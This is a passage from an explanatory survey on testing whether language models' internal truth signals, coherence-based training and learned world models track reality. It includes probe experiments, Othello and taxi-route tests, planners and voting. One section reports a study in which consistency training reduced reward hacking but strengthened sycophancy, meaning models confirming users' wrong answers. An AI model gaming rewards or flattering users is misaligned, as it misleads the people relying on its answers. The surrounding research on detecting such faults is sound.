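Even if CCS finds truth, it doesn't indicate which end of its scale is "true". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests such methods using whichever orientation gives the higher AUC. Choosing it requires knowing the correct answers, so the paper's CCS results rely on a little supervision.

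### Where a truth direction might come from

Researchers use the word "direction" for the pattern a linear probe detects, because the activations for true and false statements separate along one line through activation space. Why would learning to predict text produce such a direction?

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

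They tested the idea in a very simple world. Each training example names a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the researchers draw both at random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of example it is reading can improve its prediction of the last token. If there are very many possible attributes, the average saving is

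H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A model with a single attention layer learned the task in two phases, even when 99% of the examples were true. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even when the first pair was false. A linear separation between true and false examples emerged abruptly at about 7,500 batches, after the model had seen around a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model became less certain of the memorised attribute after a false pair.

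The attention layer combines contributions from the first subject and its attribute, which cancel if the two match. The subject "France" adds a component for the expected attribute, "Paris", and subtracts one for itself. The attribute "Paris" does the reverse, leaving nothing. The mismatched pair "France, Rome" leaves four components, whose sum has a squared length of 4 when each component has length 1.

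The model then rescales its whole internal state to a fixed length. After a true pair, less is left over from the first statement, so the memorised answer for the next subject stands out more and the model predicts it more confidently. True and false examples become linearly separable only after this rescaling.

The truth signal in this model is a comparison between a statement and what the model has memorised. In these experiments, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in training.

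The same two phases also appeared in more ordinary conditions, in small transformers trained on English sentences paired so that both were true or both were false. Llama 3 8B assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Moving its activations towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences.

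The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of the event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this type generally record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place would count as "false". The clustering may therefore reflect negation more than unreliable writers.

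Ravfogel and colleagues drew their false attributes at random, so the falsehoods did not support one another. They did not test a corpus whose falsehoods form a coherent story, so what follows is an inference from their results. If the false story is the only account of its subject, the model should memorise it as it memorises facts. A signal that compares statements with memorised associations would then mark 3 March as the true start of the Port Tamsel strike. This would fit the earlier finding that a standard probe classified most planted facts as true.

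If a corpus contains a true and a false account, mostly in separate documents, tracking which account a document follows would help the model. The resulting direction would separate the two groups of documents, and which group looked "true" would probably depend on how common each account was and what else the documents contained. An encyclopedia entry that mixes the invented strike with accurate remarks about tides and ferry engines would be hard to tell from a reliable one.

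### Information that does not reach the answer

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't show. One small exploratory study in 2026 gave Gemma 3 4B statements that were true, false but possible, or impossible. When asked to classify them, the model called 12 of the 15 possible falsehoods contradictions. But a probe trained on its activations to detect impossibility separated the two kinds of falsehood with an AUC of 1.00 on new topics.

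A truth probe on the same model separated impossible statements from true ones with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for impossible against merely false statements was 0.20. This suggests that it usually rated impossible statements as closer to true than merely false ones. A lower score on a truth probe therefore may not mean that a statement is further from the truth, and a probe trained on one kind of falsehood may treat another kind differently. These results cover only one small model and 15 topics, so they are just a reason to test for the difference elsewhere.

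Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers inside models that gave wrong ones. They asked 500 factual questions of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and examined the models just before each answer began. They counted a correct answer as readable if, in the middle layers, its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys would be other people's birthplaces.

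The result depended on how they read the activations:

| Method | Share of failures where the correct answer was readable |
|---|---|
| Passing the activations directly through the model's output step | 23–42% |
| The same, after a correction fitted for each layer | 33–43% |
| A probe trained to pick the correct answer | 27–31% |
| The same probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| The first three methods all agree | 10–16% |

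A raw figure would be misleading because even the control probe, trained on random labels, found the "correct" answer in more than one in ten failures.

The models did not give these answers because the final step scores every token, and the correct token loses if its support is even slightly below another token's. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the correct token's support to the level typical of the model's successes, that token won in 83% to 92% of all failures, but the complete answer was right in only 31% to 38%. This edit requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can't be used to correct errors.

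The models were also no closer to giving the correct answer when it was readable. Among failures where the correct token had lost by similar margins, the edit corrected readable ones less often than unreadable ones in all eight models, although the difference was clear in only five.

In 18 to 45 cases per model, the model also answered correctly when the question was formatted one way but not another. Copying the internal state from the successful version into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network, recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. But in most failures each method found no readable answer, where "readable" means only that the particular method could extract it.

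### Coherence as a training target

If a model's knowledge is better than its answers, training might make the answers reflect that knowledge more closely. Most training of this kind uses labels from people, but some researchers have tried using labels chosen for their coherence instead.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts with unlabelled items, such as proposed answers to questions, and searches for a set of true/false labels D that maximises

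U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures mutual predictability. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each item's label, given all the other items and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

Suppose α is 1 and there are three items. One set of labels has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 and no contradictions, so its score is the sum of their logarithms, −0.43. Another has probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and it marks two different answers to the same problem as true. Its logarithms add up to −1.56, and the formula subtracts 2 because it counts the contradiction once in each direction, so the score is −3.56. The search would prefer the first set.

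Predictability alone isn't enough to identify truth, because labelling everything "true" is perfectly predictable. The rule that two different answers can't both be true excludes that solution, but it allows the equally simple one of labelling everything "false".

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few items (eight worked well) and resolve any contradictions.
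2. Pick another item, favouring those that could contradict an item already labelled. Items that already have labels can come up again, which allows the search to correct early mistakes.
3. Give the item the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two items and keep the best.
5. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search.

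The last step lets the search escape from a poor set of labels early on. If a change lowers the score by 1, the chance of keeping it is 61% at a temperature of 2 but only 0.7% at 0.2.

Wen and colleagues then finetuned models on the labels that the search had found. Llama models trained this way matched models trained on correct labels at judging answers to TruthfulQA and solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. ICM did better than labels from crowdworkers for deciding which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. At identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while people managed about 60%.

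The researchers also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as a chat assistant with ICM labels. Another model, trained to rate replies, scored it about as highly on average as an assistant trained on human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and coding. The researchers at first suspected that the correct labels had leaked into the training, so they repeated the experiments with those labels removed from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

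ICM did no better than chance on a task designed to defeat it, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. It failed because nothing in what the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. The search finds a concept that the model already has and that organises the items well. On GSM8K, that concept was mathematical correctness.

Mutual predictability is close to C. I. Lewis's definition of coherence, in which each claim becomes more probable if the others are true. The isolation objection therefore applies to it too. If a model had learned the contents of the Port Tamsel documents, ICM could label "the strike began on 3 March" and "it lasted twelve days" as true and "the ferries ran on 10 March" as false. Those labels would predict one another well and contain no contradictions.

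### The case for optimising coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why such methods can work. It defines the coherence of a complete set of answers, one for each question, as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. That probability is the product of the probability of the first answer, the probability of the second given the first, and so on. ICM optimises a closely related quantity, in which the probability of each answer depends on all the others instead of only on the earlier ones.

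Their main result concerns learning from a few correct labels and many unlabelled questions. If a learner only tries to match N correct labels, many sets of answers will fit them and still be wrong elsewhere. The learner therefore subtracts a penalty from its accuracy on the labels:

penalty = √((−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

P is the probability the learner's prior gives the whole set of answers, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 labels and δ = 0.05, a set with log₂ P = −10 has a penalty of 0.36, and one with log₂ P = −40 has a penalty of 0.65. The second set, which is less coherent, would need to match about 30 percentage points more of the labels to be preferred.

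This approach guarantees the highest worst-case accuracy when its prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation of that process because it has learned from the largest sample. Pretraining therefore supplies the information that seems to come from coherence.

This explanation also implies that the method should fail where a mistake is common, because pretraining fits a model to what people wrote, including their mistakes. For example, a prior trained on the guidebook's misprint and its retellings will give a high probability to a set of answers built around the wrong opening date for the bridge. The guarantee also assumes some correct labels, and there is only a conjecture for the case with none. Qiu and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which measures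 of coherence tracked truthfulness better than a model's direct judgements did, but they did not compare their penalty with alternatives.

Others want consistency to become a general aim of training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that training usually scores each answer separately, so it can't penalise a model for giving incompatible answers to related questions. They call their remedy self-consistency. The term also refers to taking a majority vote over sampled answers, but they mean something broader. A function φ compares answers to related inputs and returns 0 if they are compatible and −1 if not. Training would maximise

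L + λ · (average of φ),

where L measures performance against outside data or rewards, and λ sets the weight of consistency.

Pres and colleagues include L because a model could otherwise avoid contradictions by giving empty or overcautious answers. They acknowledge that some kinds of consistency need outside information. For example, checking a model's estimate of its own accuracy requires information about which of its answers were right.

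One of their examples illustrates the danger, though they use it for a different purpose. A model wrongly learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, when several have reigned since. φ then rewards the model for rejecting statements that contradict this belief, so optimising φ would teach it to reject true statements about the later emperors. Only the outside data in L could counteract this.

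Pres and colleagues argue that defining φ need not be as hard as specifying good answers, because recognising that two answers are incompatible is usually easier than producing compatible ones. That seems right for direct contradictions, but a judge that shares the model's false beliefs would also flag compatible answers as conflicting.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects faults a model already has. They trained 108 models to have various faults, then applied seven methods that make a model's outputs agree with one another. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing the intended task, and two of them did so in 80% of runs. But the methods tended to increase sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy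 fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

Their explanation is that consistency training suppresses intermittent faults but can strengthen stable ones. Selection can make a fault more or less common, depending on how the faulty answers score. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and training keeps the highest-scoring of three samples. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the selected answer is sycophantic whenever at least one of the three is, which happens 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the time. If they always score lower, it is sycophantic only when all three are, which happens 0.4³ = 6% of the time.

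However, training models on their own outputs without any selection accounted for much of the drop in unstable faults. These experiments tested faulty behaviour, not false beliefs, but a coherent falsehood also stays the same however the question is asked, so consistency training could plausibly strengthen it too.

### Testing the methods on harder data

Most successes of unsupervised methods come from clean benchmarks. Canavan and colleagues built datasets with three problems common in real data: features more salient than truth, unbalanced training examples, and questions without a factual answer. They tested CCS, several other probes, and direct prompting methods on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

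They tested bootstrapped prompting, a related method that takes less compute, instead of ICM itself. The model labels examples, then labels them again with its first labels as input. Earlier work had found the resulting labels about as accurate as ICM's.

The first test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random:

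| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with this solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Unusual punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

The professor's opinion harmed the probes most, probably because it is the most salient to the model. It affected both probes trained on easy, labelled statements and probes trained without labels.

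In another test, the methods had to classify political statements either by their factual accuracy or by whether they were left-wing. When the prompt was about political leaning, all the methods classified the statements by leaning. When it was about accuracy, the results of all but one type of method still matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Similarly, when the researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

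A user could not safely predict how unbalanced training data would affect CCS. When every solution in the training set was wrong, CCS did as well as on balanced data, or better, but when every solution was right, it did significantly worse. Both imbalances should cause the same problem. If every solution is wrong, for example, every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. Canavan and colleagues had expected only the drop in performance.

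The third dataset mixed the mathematics with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to opinions. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores for the mathematics and X is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for the opinions. If the two kinds of item have the same distribution of scores, the result is 50%. If their averages are equal but the mathematics has four times the variance, it is 80%. Every method scored below 60%, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics. A strong score therefore did not show that a question had a factual answer. The contrast between the two kinds of text was artificial, though,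 and some methods may have separated them by style.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined the votes of up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would detect truth. They also tried weighting these probes by their success on easy labelled statements. The other remedy trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy statements, so that the labels could steer it away from irrelevant features. These methods sometimes did better than the originals, but none solved the problems reliably. Voting can't help much if the professor's opinion dominates the activations, because most of the probes will detect that opinion instead of truth.

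### Checks before relying on a truth signal

The results above suggest the following checks for any probe or coherence score:

1. Collect statements from the field of use whose truth someone has established without the model. Choose topics that played no part in training the probe.
2. Compare the probe with one trained on shuffled labels, and with simply asking the model. A probe that does no better than the model's own answers adds nothing.
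3. Add an expert's opinion to some prompts, making it right half the time. Report accuracy separately for right and wrong opinions.
4. Include falsehoods that the training text probably repeats, such as popular misconceptions and figures from outdated manuals.
5. Train the probe again with different proportions of true and false statements, including the proportion expected in use.
6. Include questions that have no factual answer, and check that their scores fall near the middle.

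Suppose a transport museum tests a probe on pairs of statements about bridges, one true and one false in each pair. Random guessing would pick the true statement half the time.

| Test | Probe scores the true statement higher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 88% |
| Same questions, probe trained on shuffled labels | 52% |
| An expert supports the true statement | 96% |
| An expert supports the false statement | 56% |
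| Training text mostly repeats the false statement | 24% |

The first two rows look encouraging. The two rows with experts average 76%, which looks like a modest drop but hides a 40-point gap. The probe does much worse than guessing on the last row, so it seems to follow what people wrote. If the museum used the probe to check the model's answers, the museum would become more confident in the errors that its sources had repeated most.

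The checks all use questions with known answers, so a probe that passes them may still behave differently on questions that nobody can answer yet. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed. A team can use a probe that has passed to choose which claims on such questions to investigate first, but the team shouldn't skip a claim because its score is high.

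## Testing a learned model of an environment against the real one

Checking a probe on statements about bridges requires a list of confirmed facts. For a board game, a street network or a simulated solar system, researchers don't need such a list because the rules determine every correct answer. They can train a model only on moves, turns or positions and then compare what it has learned with the environment itself.

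### Reading the board from Othello moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without access to the board or the rules. A non-linear probe could read the board position from the model's activations with high accuracy. In some situations, editing the activations to represent a different board also changed the moves the model predicted.

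Linear probes did poorly at first because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the model records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and a linear probe trained with those labels works. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, which recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

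*MetaOthello* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers have since converged on a working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. The Othello models seem to have such a representation, but a model can represent the board and still not use that representation consistently.

### Why valid moves are a weak test

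Researchers often judge learned world models by how many of their predicted moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can score well on this test with no information about the board. In one of the paper's examples, players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

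A stricter test uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, while two that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only after several moves.

Suppose a town has a two-way street with four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A van starts at A.

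| Moves so far | Van is at | Valid next moves | Valid pairs of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | B | East or west | East–east, east–west, west–east |
| East, east, west | B | East or west | East–east, east–west, west–east |
| East, east | C | East or west | East–west, west–east, west–west |

The next move alone can't distinguish B from C, but pairs of moves can. The full test has two parts:

1. Compression: take two histories that lead to the same place, and sample continuations that the model accepts after one of them. The model fails on this pair if it rejects any of them after the other. Compression precision is the average share of pairs that pass.
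2. Distinction: take histories that lead to two different places, and find the shortest continuations that are valid from the first place but not from the second. Recall is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real.

"Accepts" means that the model gives every move in the continuation a probability above some threshold, such as 1%.

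Suppose a model fails to update the van's position when the van turns back, and so treats "east, east, west" as leading to C. It accepts "east, east" after "east" but rejects it after "east, east, west", although both sequences lead to the same place. This is a compression error, even though the model's next move is still valid.

Another model might keep track of the van but treat D as a dead end. If B is the first place and C the second, this model would accept both east–east and east–west from B, but neither from C. In the real environment, only east–east distinguishes B from C. For continuations of up to two moves, the model's recall is therefore 1 and its precision is 0.5.

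### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to models trained on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The three training sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

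All three models looked excellent by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. Of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths, 97% were the shortest possible. The stricter test gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
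|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

In the detour columns, the researchers replaced each turn with a random legal one at the stated probability. The destination always remained reachable. Even at 1% per turn, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest paths fell by 30 percentage points.

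The four junctions show how this can happen. A van going from A to D should go east three times, but a detour sends it west on the third move, back to B. A model that places the van at C after these moves directs it east once more and ends the route, leaving the van at C, one junction short of D. Shortest routes never double back, so a training set made up only of shortest routes contains no examples of this kind.

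The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever a route allowed it and added a false street only when a route required one. The map from the random-walk model still contained streets that crossed over others and streets labelled north-west that ran east. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. Occasional errors by a model with the right map therefore don't explain the result.

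The same test separated two Othello models that had looked alike. The model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression precision, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When 10% of its moves were replaced at random, only 5% of its games remained legal. Games between skilled players, like shortest routes, probably cover too few situations to teach a model the whole environment.

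Vafa and colleagues also tried the method on chatbots of the time, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the procedure needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems.

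These tests require knowing the environment's true states, and the measures assume a finite number of states with fixed rules for moving between them.

### Planets and the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for.)

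Their inductive-bias probe tests how a model fills the gaps when it learns a new task from a few examples:

1. Create many small datasets in which the right answer depends only on the true state. For Othello, this can mean assigning 0 or 1 to each board position at random.
2. Finetune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Give the copies new inputs. Inputs that share a state should get the same answer, and across the datasets, inputs in different states should often get different ones.
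4. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

An orbit's state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After finetuning on 100 such datasets, the copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

The researchers then finetuned the model to predict the strength of gravity and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The program found Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions, although the oracle had an easier task because it didn't have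 to work out the state from a series of positions.

Further tests on Othello suggest that such models instead learn the parts of the board that determine which moves are legal. When the researchers finetuned models to output the whole board, many of the boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Training to predict the next move rewards a model only for the parts of the state that affect that move.

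*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure on orbits to how the data was encoded. The 2025 experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not compute an inverse-square law.

Liu and colleagues used the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, which taught the model to recover from its own small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it could use:

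| Positions available | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given only two past positions, which are enough to apply Newton's equations, encoded the force. The model given 100 fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. The ellipse-fitting model predicted future positions more accurately, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore have meant rejecting the one that had learned the force.

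An ellipse correctly describes these orbits, so whether a model uses ellipses or forces would matter mainly in new conditions, such as a second star passing nearby. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based model would work in unfamiliar situations. They used linear probes to find the force in the model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model would apply it to a new task.

### Measuring physics in generated video

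Researchers now use video generators as world models for robots, since a model that can continue a video can in principle show the result of an action. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 40 simple experiments, with 1,280 videos in total. Each model received a first frame and a description of the experiment. Software then tracked the objects and measured whether they obeyed the relevant law.

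The tests use ratios, so nobody needs to know the scale or the speed of the video. For example, a pendulum four times as long as another should take twice as long to swing. With T for the periods and L for the lengths, the error is

e = |(T₁/T₂)² / (L₁/L₂) − 1|,

and the score for this measurement is 1 / (1 + e/0.2). If the longer pendulum in a video takes only 1.5 times as long, then e = |2.25/4 − 1| = 0.44 and the score is 0.31.

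A video's overall score is 85% physics and 15% visual consistency, meaning that objects persist and move continuously. Physics counts only if the consistency score is at least 80 out of 100. Of the eight models, Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.76, and the weakest averaged 18.81. All eight scored above 93 on water levelling out in connected vessels, but none earned any physics marks for a block of ice melting with a stone inside.

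Free fall shows the gap between consistency and accuracy most clearly, because the balls fell smoothly but at the wrong rate. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the average overall score was 26.61. Consistency supplies 12 to 15 of those points, so the physics score, rescaled to 100, averaged only about 14 to 17.

Animations programmed to obey the physical laws scored 97.53 for physics, so the measurements work on clean material. They are less certain on generated video. The software ranked two videos in the same order as a human rater 52% of the time. Two people agreed 57% of the time, and a model that judged the videos directly agreed with a human rater 43% of the time.

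Looser tests produce much higher scores. In the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), well-known video models score between 4.3 and 5 out of 5 on a benchmark that checks for five kinds of violation, such as objects passing through one another. Such a check may not detect that a ball is falling at the wrong rate.

Generated videos also fall short of film of real experiments. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark of 66 experiments, each filmed twice. It corrected 57.6% of the samples, which had misleading descriptions or movements in the film unrelated to the experiment. A score of 100% means that a generated video matches the first film as closely as the second film does. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported that the model it introduced had the highest score of 17 models in September 2026, at 45.5%.

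Interactive world models let a user act inside the generated scene. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same actions to such models and to Unity, a widely used game engine. In one scene, a ball should roll into a row of dominoes, topple the first and set off the rest. Another model judged that Google's Project Genie preserved the whole chain in 3 of 15 runs. On separate questions about individual events, Genie's accuracy was only 10 percentage points below Unity's. Each step can therefore look plausible even when the sequence is wrong. Unity is itself a simplified model of physics, so agreement with it wouldn't prove that a system is right about the real world.

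### When a planner searches the model

A planner is a program that tries out many possible actions in a world model and picks those with the best predicted result, which makes the model's errors more dangerous. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a cube. The world model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm after a missed grasp. The planner chose such grasps because the model predicted that they would work.

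A planner that searches for high predicted rewards can find the model's errors without being designed to, because a prediction can be high either because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 10 points, and the model predicts this correctly. Another 20 plans are unfamiliar and worth 5 each. For each of these, the model has an independent 10% chance of predicting 15, and otherwise it correctly predicts 5. The chance that it overrates at least one is about 88%, and the planner then chooses a plan worth 5 over the one worth 10.

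The planner picks a bad plan if the model overrates at least one of the 20 unfamiliar plans, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%. It earns about 5.6 points on average, when it could have earned 10. A more thorough search makes a bad choice more likely, with a probability of 41% for 5 unfamiliar plans and over 99.9% for 100.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a general version of this. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the other is actually better. If the available policies include all the small variations on some policy, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the available policies correctly or rates them all the same. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Some of these reversals may be too small to matter, and a particular planner may never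 find the harmful ones.

There are three standard remedies.

A team can train an ensemble of several models and distrust plans on which they disagree. In the example above, suppose the planner uses the lower of two models' predictions. If their errors are independent, both overrate a given plan only 1% of the time, and the chance of picking a bad plan falls from 88% to 18%. If both models learned the same error from the same data, the chance stays at 88%. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on automated driving, points out another drawback: methods that restrict a planner to situations where its model is reliable also rule out any better plans that lie outside the data.

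**Short rollouts** start from a real recorded situation and simulate only a few steps, so errors have less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how many steps ahead it is safe to plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the probability of any outcome of a single step. Suppose a ranking error matters only when one policy beats another by more than 1 point in the model but loses to it by more than 1 point in reality. The safe horizon is then 1 + 1/√δ steps, which is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 for δ = 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The formula needs the largest error anywhere, which is hardest to estimate where there are no data. Short rollouts can also miss benefits that arrive later.

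Limiting the search to actions close to familiar ones has a similar effect. *Back on Track* (2026) uses this method for robots and reports that it reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the model.

**Fresh data** comes from carrying out the planner's choices in the real environment. The team adds the results to the training data and retrains both the model and the planner. For the robot arm, this raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. Of the three approaches, only this one brings in new information about the environment, as a tool or a source can for a text answer. But each round corrects only the errors that the planner has already found, and the retrained planner may find others. The robot arm study does not establish when the planner will start exploiting the model's errors again. Trying out bad plans can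 also be dangerous, so *SAFER* stages likely driving failures offline and has an expert annotate them.

A plan can fail because the planner missed a better one that the model rated correctly, so a failure doesn't always mean the model was wrong. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) separates search errors from model errors by running another planner with the same model, goal and computing budget. If the second planner avoids the failure, the fault lay in the search. A better search method succeeded more often than the original planner in all nine combinations of model and benchmark where the study compared them.

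A team can check whether a planner is exploiting its model by comparing predicted and actual results for plans picked at random and for plans the planner chose. In the example with 20 unfamiliar plans, the model overrates a random plan by 1 point on average, which might look acceptable, but it overrates the planner's choice by 8.8 points.

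## Using repeated and related answers to detect errors

A planner's errors show up when someone carries out its plan. Most answers from a language model can't be tested this way, so people often ask the model again, ask a related question, or ask another model, and compare the answers. Comparing answers doesn't require knowing the correct one, but it can find an error only if the answers differ.

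### Voting and semantic entropy

The simplest use of repeated answers is self-consistency voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It samples several answers to a question and returns the most common one. *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?* (Hoshino, Honda and Zhang, 2026) found that voting helped GPT-4o on both reasoning questions and questions that mainly require remembering facts.

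Voting selects the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples. A vote of five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right in 40% of samples, the same votes are right 32% and 15% of the time. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy only if it gains more on questions the model usually gets right than it loses on questions the model usually gets wrong.

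Voting among repeated answers also has less to correct in stronger models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 97.4% of 77 questions from the US law school admission test correctly, and a vote of five samples did not change that score. On 1,037 further questions, voting corrected only 18 of its first answers and made no correct answers wrong. A much smaller model gave the same answer all five times on only 22% of the 77 questions. Voting corrected ten of its first answers but changed seven from right to wrong.

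Semantic entropy uses the spread of the samples to flag doubtful answers instead of choosing among them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, for example ten. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, must be above zero, or the samples will be nearly identical.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model can judge. "3 March" and "the third of March" form one group. "In March" stays separate, because it doesn't imply the exact day.
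3. Let pᵢ be the share of answers in group i, and calculate H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
4. Flag the answer for checking if H is above a threshold, which the user sets with questions whose answers are known.

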